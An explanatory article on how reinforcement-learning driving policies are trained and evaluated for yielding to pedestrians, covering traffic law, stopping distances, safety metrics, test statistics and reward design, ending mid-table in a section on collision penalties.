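# Safety of reinforcement-learning driving policies when self-driving cars must yield to pedestrians

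## What must a self-driving car do when a person steps into the road?

A self-driving car is a vehicle in which a computer steers, accelerates and brakes instead of a human driver. In some systems, engineers write the rules for when to brake and when to go, while in others a program learns them through reinforcement learning (RL). The program drives through many simulated encounters, receives numerical scores along the way, and adjusts its behavior to earn a higher total. The result is a policy, a learned rule that turns what the car observes into an action such as braking or accelerating.

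Pedestrians are a hard case for self-driving cars because they can stop or change direction within a step and have no protection in a collision. *Modeling Interactions of Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Trumpp, Bayerlein and Gesbert, 2021) cites an American insurance study of about 224,000 crashes between 2005 and 2009 in which the front of a car hit a pedestrian. In 95% of these crashes, the pedestrian was crossing a street.

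### The duty to yield

Yielding means slowing, stopping or waiting so that a pedestrian can cross without changing pace or path. When a driver must yield depends mostly on where the pedestrian is. In California, drivers must yield to anyone crossing in a marked crosswalk, or in an unmarked crosswalk at an intersection, according to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21950*. The law firm Shouse Law Group explains that an ordinary street corner usually counts as a crosswalk even if it isn't painted. A driver approaching a pedestrian in either kind of crosswalk must also slow down or do whatever else is necessary to keep that person safe.

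Under section 21954, in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a pedestrian outside any crosswalk must yield to vehicles close enough to be an immediate hazard. Many studies call this jaywalking, a term that also covers crossing against a signal and does not necessarily imply fault. But the same section still requires drivers to take due care toward any pedestrian on the roadway. Section 21950 likewise requires due care toward a pedestrian who breaks the rules by darting off the curb at a crosswalk. A self-driving car may therefore have to brake even when it has no duty to yield.

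British rules have a similar effect but work differently. Under the Highway Code's *Introduction*, drivers "MUST" give way to pedestrians on a zebra crossing, which is a legal requirement, and "should" give way to people waiting to cross there or at a junction the driver is turning into. The "should" rules are advice, though a court can consider a breach when it decides liability. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* goes further. It says drivers do not have the right of way "in any circumstance" and tells them to give way whenever that can help to avoid an incident.

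Legislators wrote most of these rules for human drivers, and regulators are now adapting them to driverless cars. Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a police officer who sees a driverless car commit an alleged traffic violation has been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer since July 1, 2026. In June, UN News (2026) reported that a UN forum had adopted a global regulation requiring automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. The regulation is not yet in force. A notice dated July 30 from the United Nations (2026) opened a six-month objection period, and the regulation will be rejected if more than a fifth of the contracting parties object in that time.

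The European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian from the car (occlusion), the car must, at a minimum, cut its speed by 20 km/h before impact. The regulation's table of example responses lists "Yield, decelerate, stop" both for a person inside a crosswalk and for a person outside one.

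The European Transport Safety Council and two other organizations objected to the 5 km/h figure while the rules were still a draft. Their *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)* points out that 5 km/h is roughly an average walking speed, so using it as a maximum leaves out the half of the population that walks faster. The objection is reasonable, since three of the five typical walking speeds that Trumpp and colleagues build into their simulated pedestrians are above 5 km/h. The final text does not extend the unconditional guarantee to faster walkers, but it does require a manufacturer whose car switches from avoiding a collision to softening it to show that the switch makes people safer.

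### Stopping distance and approach speed

No rule can require a car to stop in less space than physics allows. A car that detects a person keeps moving at full speed until the brakes act, and then needs more road to shed its speed:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

Suppose a person appears 15 meters ahead of a car that starts braking after 0.5 seconds and brakes firmly, at 7 m/s² (losing 7 meters per second of speed every second).

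| Speed | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Total | Result at 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.2 m | 5.0 m | 9.1 m | stops with 5.9 m left |
| 40 km/h | 5.6 m | 8.8 m | 14.4 m | stops with 0.6 m left |
| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 13.8 m | 20.7 m | hits at 32 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 8.3 m | 19.8 m | 28.2 m | hits at 49 km/h |

Between the second and third rows, an extra 10 km/h of approach speed turns a near miss into an impact at 32 km/h. The difference is this large because each meter of braking reduces the square of the car's speed by a fixed amount, so the car loses most of its speed in the last few meters before it stops. When the 50 km/h car reaches the pedestrian, it has used 58% of the braking distance it needs but lost only 36% of its speed. Under these assumptions, the car can stop in time only if it approaches at about 41 km/h or less.

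Faster reactions would help quite a lot, up to a point. The road safety charity Brake reports that official British stopping distances assume a human reaction time of 0.67 seconds, while the research body TRL put the real average at 1.5 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at 50 km/h travels almost 21 meters before braking, and hits the person in the example at full speed. A computer that reacted instantly would stop in time. At 60 km/h, even a car that reacted instantly would hit the person at about 30 km/h. Oxfordshire County Council warns in *Cut your speed* that braking takes twice as long in the wet. At half the braking rate, the 30 km/h car needs about 14 of its 15 meters to stop.

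The EU rules use a similar calculation. They assume a delay of 0.1 seconds, another 0.3 seconds for the brakes to reach full force, and braking of 6 m/s². They use these values to set the shortest time-to-collision (the seconds until car and pedestrian would meet if both kept their speed and direction) at which a car must still avoid someone who starts to cross. This limit is 0.94 seconds at 30 km/h and 1.41 seconds at 50 km/h, or roughly 8 and 20 meters of road. A person 15 meters ahead of a 50 km/h car is only 1.08 seconds away, so the formula doesn't require the car to avoid hitting them. If a parked van had hidden that person, the car in the table would also fall slightly short of the EU minimum, because it slows by 18 km/h before impact and the rules require 20.

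In some cases, then, the car's speed before the person becomes visible determines whether it hits them. At 50 km/h, nothing the policy does in the last second can prevent the collision, while at 30 km/h almost any competent braking will. Human drivers have long received similar advice. Cheshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Stopping distances* tells them to pick a speed that lets them stop "well within the distance you can see to be clear", and the Highway Code's *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)* warns that pedestrians, especially children, may step out unexpectedly. Yielding therefore has to include slowing down near places where a person might emerge. This lengthens every trip, including the great majority on which nobody steps out, so a learning program will very easily detect the delay.

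### Which part of the car is learned

Engineers usually divide a self-driving system into four jobs. Perception turns camera, radar and laser readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will go next. Planning chooses what the car should do, such as slow down to let a pedestrian cross. Control converts that choice into pedal and steering commands. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) uses broader categories. It classes perceiving, planning and choosing a speed as "tactical" functions, and moment-to-moment control of steering and brakes, along with immediate reactions to avoid a crash, as "operational" ones.

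In research on yielding, the learned policy mostly replaces planning, and often only the part that sets the car's speed. In *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection Using Deep Q-Network* (Mokhtari and Wagner, 2021), for example, the car turns left through an intersection crowded with pedestrians, following a preset path of a hundred points. The policy picks one of four settings, from full brake to full throttle, and conventional software handles the rest. The policy of Trumpp and colleagues chooses among six rates of acceleration and braking on a straight road, and does not steer either.

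Neither system has a separate module that forecasts the pedestrian's path, so if anticipating people improves the score, the network has to learn to do it during training. Perception errors are mostly left out. Mokhtari and Wagner assume that the car's information about pedestrians is accurate and sufficient at every step. A policy that yields perfectly under that assumption could still hit someone whom a real car's sensors detected half a second late, for the reasons in the table above.

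### One crossing as a decision problem

A car approaches a crossing with no signal, where a woman is standing at the curb. Each simulated run of this encounter is called an episode. It ends when the car gets past safely, hits her, or runs out of time. The time limit is 15 seconds in the simulation of Trumpp and colleagues and 45 seconds in that of Mokhtari and Wagner.

Within an episode, the same loop repeats many times a second. The car observes the scene, the policy chooses an action, the scene changes, and the program returns a reward, which is a number that the policy is trained to maximize over time. A typical design subtracts a little for every moment that passes and a lot for a collision. Only the relative sizes of these penalties train the policy to put a person's safety ahead of arriving on time.

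Since braking now may pay off only later, the program maximizes a sum of rewards over the whole episode, and it usually counts later rewards for less. This is discounting:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, normally a little below 1. Small differences in γ matter more than they seem to. Mokhtari and Wagner use 0.95 in a simulation that runs at 15 steps per second, so a penalty one second away counts for 46% of its full size, and a penalty three seconds away for about 10%. A car at 50 km/h is about three seconds from a crossing 40 meters ahead, and should already be taking it into account. By default, discounting favors immediate rewards over later ones, but a designer can compensate, for example by penalizing unsafe speed as it happens instead of waiting for the crash.

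If the car could see everything relevant, the problem would be a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything needed to predict the next one, so the history adds nothing. The car's sensor readings don't meet this condition at a crossing, because what happens next depends on whether a pedestrian is about to cross or is waiting for a friend, and no sensor measures that.

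The standard tool for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process with the observations the car can receive and the probability of each observation given the true state. The woman's intention is the hidden part of the state, and her position and movement are the observations. The car can then assign a probability to each thing she might intend and update these probabilities, together called a belief, with each new observation.

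Suppose that 30% of people who stand at this curb mean to cross right away. The woman leans forward. Say that 80% of people about to cross do this, and 20% of the others. By Bayes' rule the probability that she is about to cross becomes

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

and a sensible car starts to brake, although she has not yet set foot on the road. The framework also explains a second benefit of slowing early, on top of the shorter stopping distance. At 30 km/h the last 15 meters take 1.8 seconds instead of 1.1, which is time in which she may reveal what she intends.

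Published studies do not always use the framework this way. Trumpp and colleagues call their problem a POMDP, but they hide the exact values of the car's measurements, which the simulation disturbs with random noise of about 5%, and do not include intention as a hidden variable. The car also receives the pace at which the pedestrian will walk once she sets off, which no real car could know while she stands still. Mokhtari and Wagner treat the scene as fully visible, partly because they judge that POMDP methods become unworkable as road users are added. In both studies, the network acts only on information from the present moment, so it has no direct way to build up a belief from a sequence of small hints.

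### Learning by trial and error, in a simulator

Two training methods recur in this research. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates the total discounted reward that will follow each available action, so the car can take the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how much each update can change the policy. A DQN requires a short list of possible actions, such as four throttle settings, whereas PPO can also produce a continuous value, such as an exact braking force.

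Both methods have to try bad actions to learn that they are bad. Mokhtari and Wagner's car begins training by choosing its throttle setting entirely at random, then gradually relies more on the network. Trumpp and colleagues train for 8,000 episodes, with actions chosen completely at random in the first 250. Each episode starts with the car travelling at 30 to 50 km/h, one to five seconds from the crossing. Doing this on a real street would require someone to walk several hundred times in front of a car that was accelerating and braking at random.

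Random driving causes problems even where nobody can get hurt. In early runs by Trumpp and colleagues, the car kept stopping because it chose actions at random and its braking options were stronger than its accelerating ones. This made the learning unstable, and the researchers fixed it by making acceleration more likely during the random phase.

Researchers train these policies in simulators, where a crash harms no one and the same crossing can be replayed with one detail changed. Trumpp and colleagues wrote a simple two-dimensional simulator with one car, a straight road and a pedestrian represented as a point. They suggest moving next to a richer simulator and name CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving that much of this research uses and that Mokhtari and Wagner had already adopted. CARLA provides the streets, moves the vehicles and pedestrians, and carries out the policy's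 throttle and brake commands. In Mokhtari and Wagner's setup, each episode starts with five to thirty pedestrians and five more join every ten seconds, all walking to random destinations at up to 1.8 meters per second.

CARLA can also report the exact position and speed of every pedestrian, which researchers call privileged state. Mokhtari and Wagner build the policy's entire representation of the intersection from this data. A car on a real road has to estimate the same quantities from its sensors, so its estimates contain errors and leave out some people who are hidden from view.

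## How is safety at a crossing measured?

Researchers score encounters between cars and pedestrians in many ways, and the same encounter can look safe on one measure and alarming on another. For example, suppose a car is traveling at 36 km/h (10 m/s) toward a crossing with no signal. When its front bumper is 20 meters away, a woman steps off the curb and walks across at 1.5 m/s. The car is 2 meters wide and its near side will pass 1.5 meters from the curb, so she is in its path from 1.0 to 2.33 seconds after she steps out. If neither changes speed, the car hits her after 2.0 seconds.

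If the car starts to brake after half a second, but gently, at 2.5 m/s², it reaches the pedestrian's walking line after 2.5 seconds, still doing 18 km/h. It passes behind her a sixth of a second after she has left its path. The figures below treat her as a point.

### Counting collisions

The most common measure is the simplest:

collision rate = episodes with a collision / all episodes

A collision rate counts the close pass just described as a success, just like an encounter in which the car stopped ten meters short. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021), a review of about forty such measures, notes that a yes-or-no record of accidents misses dangerous situations that end without one. A collision rate also gives a touch at 5 km/h the same weight as an impact at 50 km/h.

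Rates per episode are hard to compare across studies because the amount of exposure in an episode varies. For Trumpp and colleagues, an episode is one pedestrian crossing one road. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty* (Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues, 2026) simulates a drive of up to 50 seconds across a small map with 12 pedestrians. The car's 14% collision rate is per drive, so its rate per pedestrian it meets must be lower. Road statistics avoid this problem by counting crashes per mile.

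Studies also define collisions differently. Mokhtari and Wagner count an episode as a collision if the car hits a pedestrian. Aryan and colleagues count a collision when the centers of the car and a pedestrian come within 1.5 meters of each other. On a car 4.5 meters long and 2 meters wide, the size that Mokhtari and Wagner assume, the front bumper is 2.25 meters from the center. The 1.5-meter definition would not count a collision if the middle of the bumper touched someone and the car then stopped within 0.75 meters, but it would count a person standing half a meter from the car's door as hit. Other researchers use the same distance to mark a near miss. A review by Orfanou, Vlahogianni and Yannis, *Assessing Traffic Safety of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction at Intersections, Mid-Block Crossings and Jaywalking*, includes it as a threshold for critical conflicts.

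### Measuring near misses

Collisions are rare, so traffic researchers have long counted near misses as well, using what are called surrogate safety measures. The most direct is the minimum distance, the smallest gap between car and pedestrian during the encounter. In the example it is 24 centimeters. Minimum distance does not account for speed, even though a gap that would be unremarkable for a car moving at walking pace in a parking lot is frightening at 18 km/h.

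Time-to-collision (TTC) takes speed into account:

TTC = distance / closing speed, as long as the two are on a collision course

When the woman steps out, the car is 20 meters away and moving at 10 m/s, so TTC is 20 / 10 = 2.0 seconds. After 1.5 seconds the car is 6.25 meters away and has slowed to 7.5 m/s, so TTC is 0.83 seconds. A moment later, the car has slowed just enough that she would clear its path before it arrived if both kept their current speeds. TTC then jumps to infinity, even though she is still in front of a car that is 6 meters away and traveling at 27 km/h.

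Westhofen and colleagues explain that time-to-collision (TTC) is often infinite at intersections. TTC was designed for one car following another, where the paths coincide. When paths cross, TTC is finite only if the car and the pedestrian would occupy the same spot at the same moment, and a small change in either speed can prevent that. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a synthetic set of accident scenes in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*. Of the pedestrians TTC marked as critical, 99% were critical, but TTC identified only 3% of all critical pedestrians. Part of that shortfall comes from a cautious definition of "critical", which includes people who could reach the car's path only by changing direction. Even so, a low number of TTC alarms at a crossing is very weak evidence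 of safety.

A single lowest value also hides how long the danger lasted. Time-integrated TTC adds up how far TTC falls below a threshold, and for how long:

time-integrated TTC = ∫ (threshold − TTC) dt, over the time when TTC is below the threshold

The example scores 0.33 s² with a threshold of 1.5 seconds and 2.45 s², more than seven times as much, with a threshold of 3 seconds, so figures from two studies can be compared only if the thresholds match. Like TTC, the measure misses any risk that remains once TTC becomes infinite, because it stops accumulating at that point.

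Post-encroachment time (PET) needs no prediction. It is the time between the first road user leaving the shared patch of road and the second one reaching it:

PET = arrival of the second − departure of the first

Here PET is 2.5 − 2.33 = 0.17 seconds, so it captures the close call that TTC missed. But PET can only be calculated afterward, and it doesn't measure speed. It can also be high in a severe encounter if someone takes fright and stops. *In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users*, a review of measures for pedestrians and cyclists, describes a car that brakes in front of a pedestrian, who then waits a few seconds before going on. The wait makes PET high, which suggests an uneventful crossing.

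Researchers have not agreed on a threshold that separates normal encounters from dangerous ones. Orfanou and colleagues found that different studies used PET thresholds of 1, 1.5 and 3 seconds, and TTC thresholds from about 1 second to more than 3. The link between these measures and pedestrian crashes is also weaker than their popularity suggests. Almost every validation study reviewed in *In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users* found that places with more near misses had more crashes, but only one of those studies focused on pedestrians, and it found no correlation between PET and crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) concludes that surrogate measures are reliable for ranking how severe situations are but not for estimating absolute risk. A policy that halves the number of encounters with a TTC under 1.5 seconds has probably become safer, but nobody can calculate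 how many fewer pedestrians it will hit.

### Braking and impact speed

Another approach is to ask how hard the car would have to brake. The deceleration needed to stop before reaching the pedestrian is

required deceleration = speed² / (2 × distance)

The required deceleration is 100 / 40 = 2.5 m/s² when the woman steps out and 3.3 m/s² half a second later, when the car begins to brake. The car brakes less hard than that, so the required deceleration keeps rising. It reaches 4.5 m/s² when TTC jumps to infinity, and 2.0 seconds after she steps out it passes 7 m/s², roughly the limit of firm braking on a dry road. For the last third of a second that she is in front of the car, it could no longer stop in time. If she had tripped, it would have hit her at up to 18 km/h.

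This makes required deceleration probably the most informative single number for a yielding car, though it must be defined carefully. *A Probabilistic Framework for Estimating the Risk of Pedestrian-Vehicle Conflicts at Intersections* (2022) distinguishes the deceleration needed to stop and give way from the smaller deceleration needed to just miss the pedestrian. In the example, the smaller value is only 2.0 m/s² when braking begins, so by that standard the car braked harder than necessary. The same paper warns that measures based on actual braking can indicate conflicts that never existed, because a car may brake sharply when nobody is in danger.

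If the car does hit someone, the most important number is the speed of impact. With constant braking from a known distance it is

impact speed = √(initial speed² − 2 × braking × distance)

Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, estimated what happens to people at each speed from 202 American crashes. For an average adult and an average vehicle in their data, with speed in km/h, their formula is

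risk of serious injury or death = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.091 × (speed − 42.79) − 0.460))

A similar formula gives the risk of death alone. Together they produce these figures:

| Impact speed | Serious injury or death | Death |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 18 km/h | 6% | 0.2% |
| 32 km/h | 19% | 1% |
| 36 km/h | 25% | 2% |
| 50 km/h | 55% | 8% |

In the earlier stopping-distance example, approaching at 60 km/h instead of 50 raised the impact speed from 32 to 49 km/h. On this curve, the risk of serious injury or death rises from about one in five to more than one in two.

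The curve doesn't cover the children who are most likely to run into the road, because Monfort and Mueller left out everyone under 16. Injury risk also depends on the vehicle's shape. At 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury is 52% for a typical car and 91% for a typical pickup, whose hood is 33 centimeters higher. Weight makes little difference because even a small car vastly outweighs a person, according to *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), where Monfort works. A simulator that represents the vehicle as a generic rectangle can report impact speed, but researchers can't infer much about injury from it without specifying what kind of vehicle the rectangle represents.

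### Yielding, and what it costs

None of these measures records whether the car gave way. For that, researchers count yielding violations:

violation rate = encounters in which the car failed to yield / encounters in which it had to

*Traffic Rule-Embedded Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles in Pedestrian-Vehicle Conflicts* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed crossing conflicts from recordings of drivers in Shanghai and replaced the drivers with a learned policy. Yielding violations fell from 102 to 0, while time-integrated time-to-collision (TTC) fell by only 37.5%. The violation count depends on how the rule defines a violation. In the close pass above, the woman crossed first and never changed pace, so a rule about who goes first would count it as yielding, but a rule that requires the car to be able to stop would not.

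Yielding also causes delay, which is the extra time the car takes compared with an empty crossing. Studies may also count hard braking, and Orfanou and colleagues give 3 m/s² as a typical threshold. The table compares the close pass with two other versions of the same encounter. In the second, the car brakes at 3.6 m/s² and stops a meter short of the woman's path. In the third, the car never brakes. She sees this after 0.8 seconds, hurries back to the curb, and sets off again 3.5 seconds after she first stepped out. In any version where the car slows, it then returns to full speed at 2 m/s².

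| | Passes close behind her | Stops for her | Drives on, she retreats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | no | no | no |
| Minimum distance | 0.2 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Lowest TTC | 0.8 s | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Time-integrated TTC (1.5 s threshold) | 0.33 s² | 0.09 s² | 0.05 s² |
| PET | 0.2 s | 2.0 s | 2.1 s |
| Hardest braking | 2.5 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² | none |
| Delay to the car | 1.1 s | 3.9 s | none |

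The car that ignored the pedestrian scores as well as or better than the car that stopped for her on every line. It scores better on comfort because only the car that stopped had a hard-braking event. Only a yielding measure based on the pedestrian's behavior can distinguish the two. *In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users* proposes one such approach, which is to look for sudden changes in how fast a person steps.

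Aryan and colleagues tested one driving policy against two kinds of simulated pedestrian. The car hit someone in 20% of drives when the pedestrians always kept walking, and in 16% when they had learned to wait for a fast-approaching car. Since the policy was the same in both tests, the improvement came entirely from the pedestrians giving way to the car.

A car that never moves has no collisions, no violations and an infinite time to collision. Researchers therefore need to report the share of episodes in which the car fails to get through before time runs out. One of Mokhtari and Wagner's policies had no collisions in 250 test episodes at the intersection where it had trained, but it ran out of time or broke the speed limit in 8% of them. In Aryan and colleagues' tests, a car that steers and accelerates at random collides in 25% of drives, compared with 33% for their best hand-written policy.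 The random car looks safer only because it rarely reaches its goal, succeeding in 11% of drives, compared with 35% for the hand-written policy.

### How many clean encounters are enough?

A policy that hits nobody in testing may still hit people, and simple arithmetic shows how often. If the true collision rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

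(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a car completes n test episodes without a collision, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate is about 3/n. After 500 such episodes, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or one collision in about 167 encounters. At that rate, a car that met 20 crossing pedestrians a day would hit one roughly every eight days. For the 250 collision-free episodes of Mokhtari and Wagner, the upper bound is 1.2%.

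Showing that the collision rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 encounters without a collision, or about 474,000 if there is one collision. That many encounters would be very hard to collect on a real street, but a fast simulator can run them quickly. Aryan and colleagues' simulator ran about 558,000 steps per second during training on one consumer graphics card. At 500 steps per drive, it could run 300,000 drives in about four and a half minutes, though they tested each policy on 500 drives.

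The rule also assumes that the encounters are independent and the test scenarios occur in the same proportions as on the road. Running nearly the same encounter 300,000 times provides little more evidence than running it once.

Small samples also make it hard to tell which policy is safer. Mokhtari and Wagner's simplest method avoided collisions in 99% of episodes, and two refined versions did so in 100%. Over 250 episodes, that is a difference of two or three collisions. If two policies were equally safe and had three collisions between them, all three would fall on the simplest method one time in eight, so the test can't show that the refinements made the car safer. A larger gap is more convincing. Fu and colleagues compared their policy with one trained only to avoid collisions. Their policy had no collisions and the other had seven. If the two were equally safe, all seven collisions would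 fall on the second policy less than 1% of the time.

### Training runs and baselines

Running more test episodes gives a better estimate of one policy's safety, but it doesn't show whether the training method would produce an equally safe policy again. Training starts from random network weights and proceeds through random actions and random encounters, all generated from a number called the seed. With a different seed, the same program can produce a policy that drives noticeably differently.

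Suppose a method produces policies with an average collision rate of 14%, and the rate typically varies by 4 percentage points from one training run to the next. Training once and testing on 500 episodes estimates the method's average with a typical error of 4.3 points. Testing on 50,000 episodes instead reduces the error only to 4.0. Training five times and testing each policy on 500 episodes reduces it to 1.9, with a twentieth as many test episodes in total. Aryan and colleagues found that training the pedestrians alongside the car lowered its collision rate from 20% to 14%. They tested over 500 episodes each, so chance differences in the test scenarios are unlikely to explain a gap that size. However, they report no repeated training runs, so the gap could still be due to chance variation between runs.

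Someone who wants to put a specific policy on the road only needs to know how safe that policy is, and thousands of tests of it would address that question. But the policy would need testing again after every round of retraining.

Finally, how good a result looks depends on what the policy was compared with. Mokhtari and Wagner's policies look excellent beside the hand-written one that comes with CARLA, but that policy hit someone in 62% of episodes at the first intersection, so almost any competent driver would look good beside it. The best hand-written policy in the study by Aryan and colleagues steers toward its goal at full throttle and doesn't brake for people. The learned policy cut the collision rate from 33% to 14%, a large relative improvement, but it still hit someone in about one drive out of seven, at no more than 30 km/h. Aryan and colleagues describe the 14% as a relative result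 under deliberately difficult jaywalking, not a guarantee of safety.

A more useful baseline would be a competent human driver, or a simple rule that slows the car whenever it could not stop for a person stepping out. Fu and colleagues compare their policy with human drivers, but they chose encounters that had turned into conflicts while a human was driving, which biases the comparison against the human drivers. A fair comparison would also include the ordinary encounters that those drivers handled without trouble.

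## How is a driving policy trained to yield?

Trumpp and colleagues published their driving policy in 2021 and revised the paper in 2022. Newer systems are far larger, but this one is simple enough to follow from the car's inputs to its results. The scenario involves one car and one pedestrian at an unmarked crossing where neither has priority.

### One car and one pedestrian

The car receives nine pieces of information ten times a second: its own speed and acceleration, the time-to-collision (TTC), the pedestrian's current speed, usual walking speed, relative position and remaining distance to the far side, the width of the street, and the side the pedestrian starts from. A deep Q-network uses these to choose one of six accelerations (−9.8, −5.8, −3.8, 0, 1 and 3 m/s²). Braking at 9.8 m/s² is an emergency stop, well above the 7 m/s² that counts as firm braking on a dry road.

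The reward at each step is

reward = −0.01 − (10 if the car hits the pedestrian) − (0.05 if it exceeds 50 km/h)

The speeding penalty is small enough that the car can still accelerate out of danger. No term rewards the car for letting the pedestrian go first, so if the car yields, it does so because yielding is the way to avoid a collision that loses the least reward.

The car tries random actions during the first 800 of its 8,000 training episodes. The program keeps the latest 50,000 steps in memory and trains the network on random samples of them. During training, a collision means the pedestrian came within 1.5 meters of the car's body, but in testing the margin is 0.5 meters. A car that has learned to keep 1.5 meters clear can therefore misjudge by up to a meter without a collision in the test. Trumpp and colleagues widened the training margin after early results showed that doing so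 reduced collisions. They repeated the training eight times and reported the median result.

### What the collision rates show

The car faces two kinds of pedestrian. The scripted pedestrian starts walking if the time to collision (TTC) is at least 3 seconds or the car is already 4 meters past the crossing, and otherwise waits. The learned pedestrian is a second deep Q-network that trains alongside the car and receives the same penalties for delay and collisions. To imitate human misjudgment, the simulator multiplies each of the pedestrian's observations by (1 + n), where n is a random error with a typical size between 0 and 50%. The noise in the car's observations stays at 5%.

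With pedestrian noise of 0% or 10%, the median collision rate was 0% for both the scripted and the learned pedestrian. With the scripted pedestrian, the median reached 0.135% at 50% noise, or about one crossing in 740, and the car's average time to get through rose from 4.7 to 5.7 seconds. With the learned pedestrian, the highest median was 0.125%, at 30% noise. Some training runs did worse, and at 40% noise the upper end of the reported range was 0.304%. The paper doesn't give the number of test episodes, so readers can't calculate how high the true collision rate might be when the measured rate is 0%.

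These rates are low largely because of the rule the scripted pedestrian follows. The table shows how hard a car at 50 km/h would have to brake to stop for someone who steps out at a given TTC, and how often the pedestrian would misread that TTC as 3 seconds or more. The calculations are for a car 4.5 meters long that starts braking after a tenth of a second.

| True TTC | Braking needed | Misread at 10% noise | Misread at 50% noise |
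|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | 2.6 m/s² | no error needed | no error needed |
| 2.5 s | 3.2 m/s² | 2.3% per look | 34% per look |
| 2.0 s | 4.1 m/s² | 1 in 3.5 million | 16% |
| 1.5 s | 5.8 m/s² | practically never | 2.3% |
| 1.0 s | 9.9 m/s² | practically never | 0.003% |

Without noise, pedestrians never step out less than 3 seconds ahead of the car, and the mildest of its three brake settings is always enough. At 10% noise, they almost never step out less than 2 seconds ahead. The car needs its full brakes only when a pedestrian steps out around 1 second ahead, which happens about three times in 100,000 looks even at 50% noise. The car could therefore probably have avoided most of the collisions.

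The results of a hand-written controller support this reading. It also had no collisions at the two lowest noise levels, and the learned policies were safer than the controller only at the two highest. At low noise, the test is too easy to distinguish a good policy from a mediocre one.

It is also a weak test of yielding. Episodes start with a time to collision of 1 to 5 seconds, so in half of them the car begins less than 3 seconds away. A scripted pedestrian who perceives this correctly will wait as long as the car keeps coming, and the car earns its best score by driving straight on. Those episodes count as collision-free even though the car never yields.

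### How much risk the reward accepts

Each second of delay costs 0.1 and a collision costs 10, so one second of the car's time is worth one percentage point of collision risk. Suppose the car can either go now or wait 3 seconds. Waiting costs 0.3, and, ignoring discounting, it is worthwhile only if

10 × (collision risk if the car goes − collision risk if it waits) > 0.3

The car scores better on average by going if waiting would lower the risk of a collision by less than 3 percentage points. The scoring can therefore favor taking a 2% chance of hitting someone to save 3 seconds, which would be dangerous driving if a human did it.

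The trained car still hits far fewer than 3% of pedestrians, because in most of these encounters it can remove nearly all the risk by slowing for a moment. The reward is a poor guide when removing a small risk takes a long time, for example when someone hesitates at the curb but will probably stay there.

Driving policies can learn to accept more collisions in exchange for speed. *BXRL* (2026) followed a simulated highway car through training, with other vehicles as the hazard. The car first learned to slow down and stay in the right-hand lane, and a survival score rose from 0.04 to 0.85. With further training, it learned to speed up and collided more often, but its total reward still rose because the extra reward for speed outweighed the extra penalties.

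Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found the same problem across the field. They tested nine published driving rewards by comparing the score for a drive that crashes halfway with the score for staying parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. For the other two, they calculated how often a car would have to crash before staying parked scored higher than driving. Even the stricter of the two gave driving the higher score for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they roughly estimated a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American would.

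Trumpp and colleagues' reward easily passes the first test. A car that stands still until the 15-second limit loses 1.5 points, compared with 10 for a collision. The second test is harder to pass. A typical drive through the crossing takes 4.7 seconds and loses about 0.47 points, so driving has a higher expected reward than standing still whenever the collision risk is below roughly 10%.

### Why a bigger penalty is hard to learn from

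Raising the collision penalty can discourage a policy from taking risks to save time, but a very large penalty makes the policy harder to train. If saving 3 seconds earns a reward of 0.3, and the car should accept only a one-in-a-million risk of collision to do so, the penalty must be 0.3 / 0.000001 = 300,000. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) shows that if a collision has probability p and penalty r, the variance of an episode's total reward grows roughly as p × r². If collisions become rarer and the penalty rises in proportion, the average loss stays the same but comes from fewer, much larger losses.

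The table applies this to the 3-second wait. The last column gives the number of episodes needed to estimate a policy's average reward with a typical error of 0.1, which is just small enough to detect a reward difference of 0.3.

| Collision penalty | Risk accepted to save 3 s | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 in 100 | about 300 |
| 300 | 1 in 1,000 | about 9,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 900,000 |
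| 300,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 9 million |

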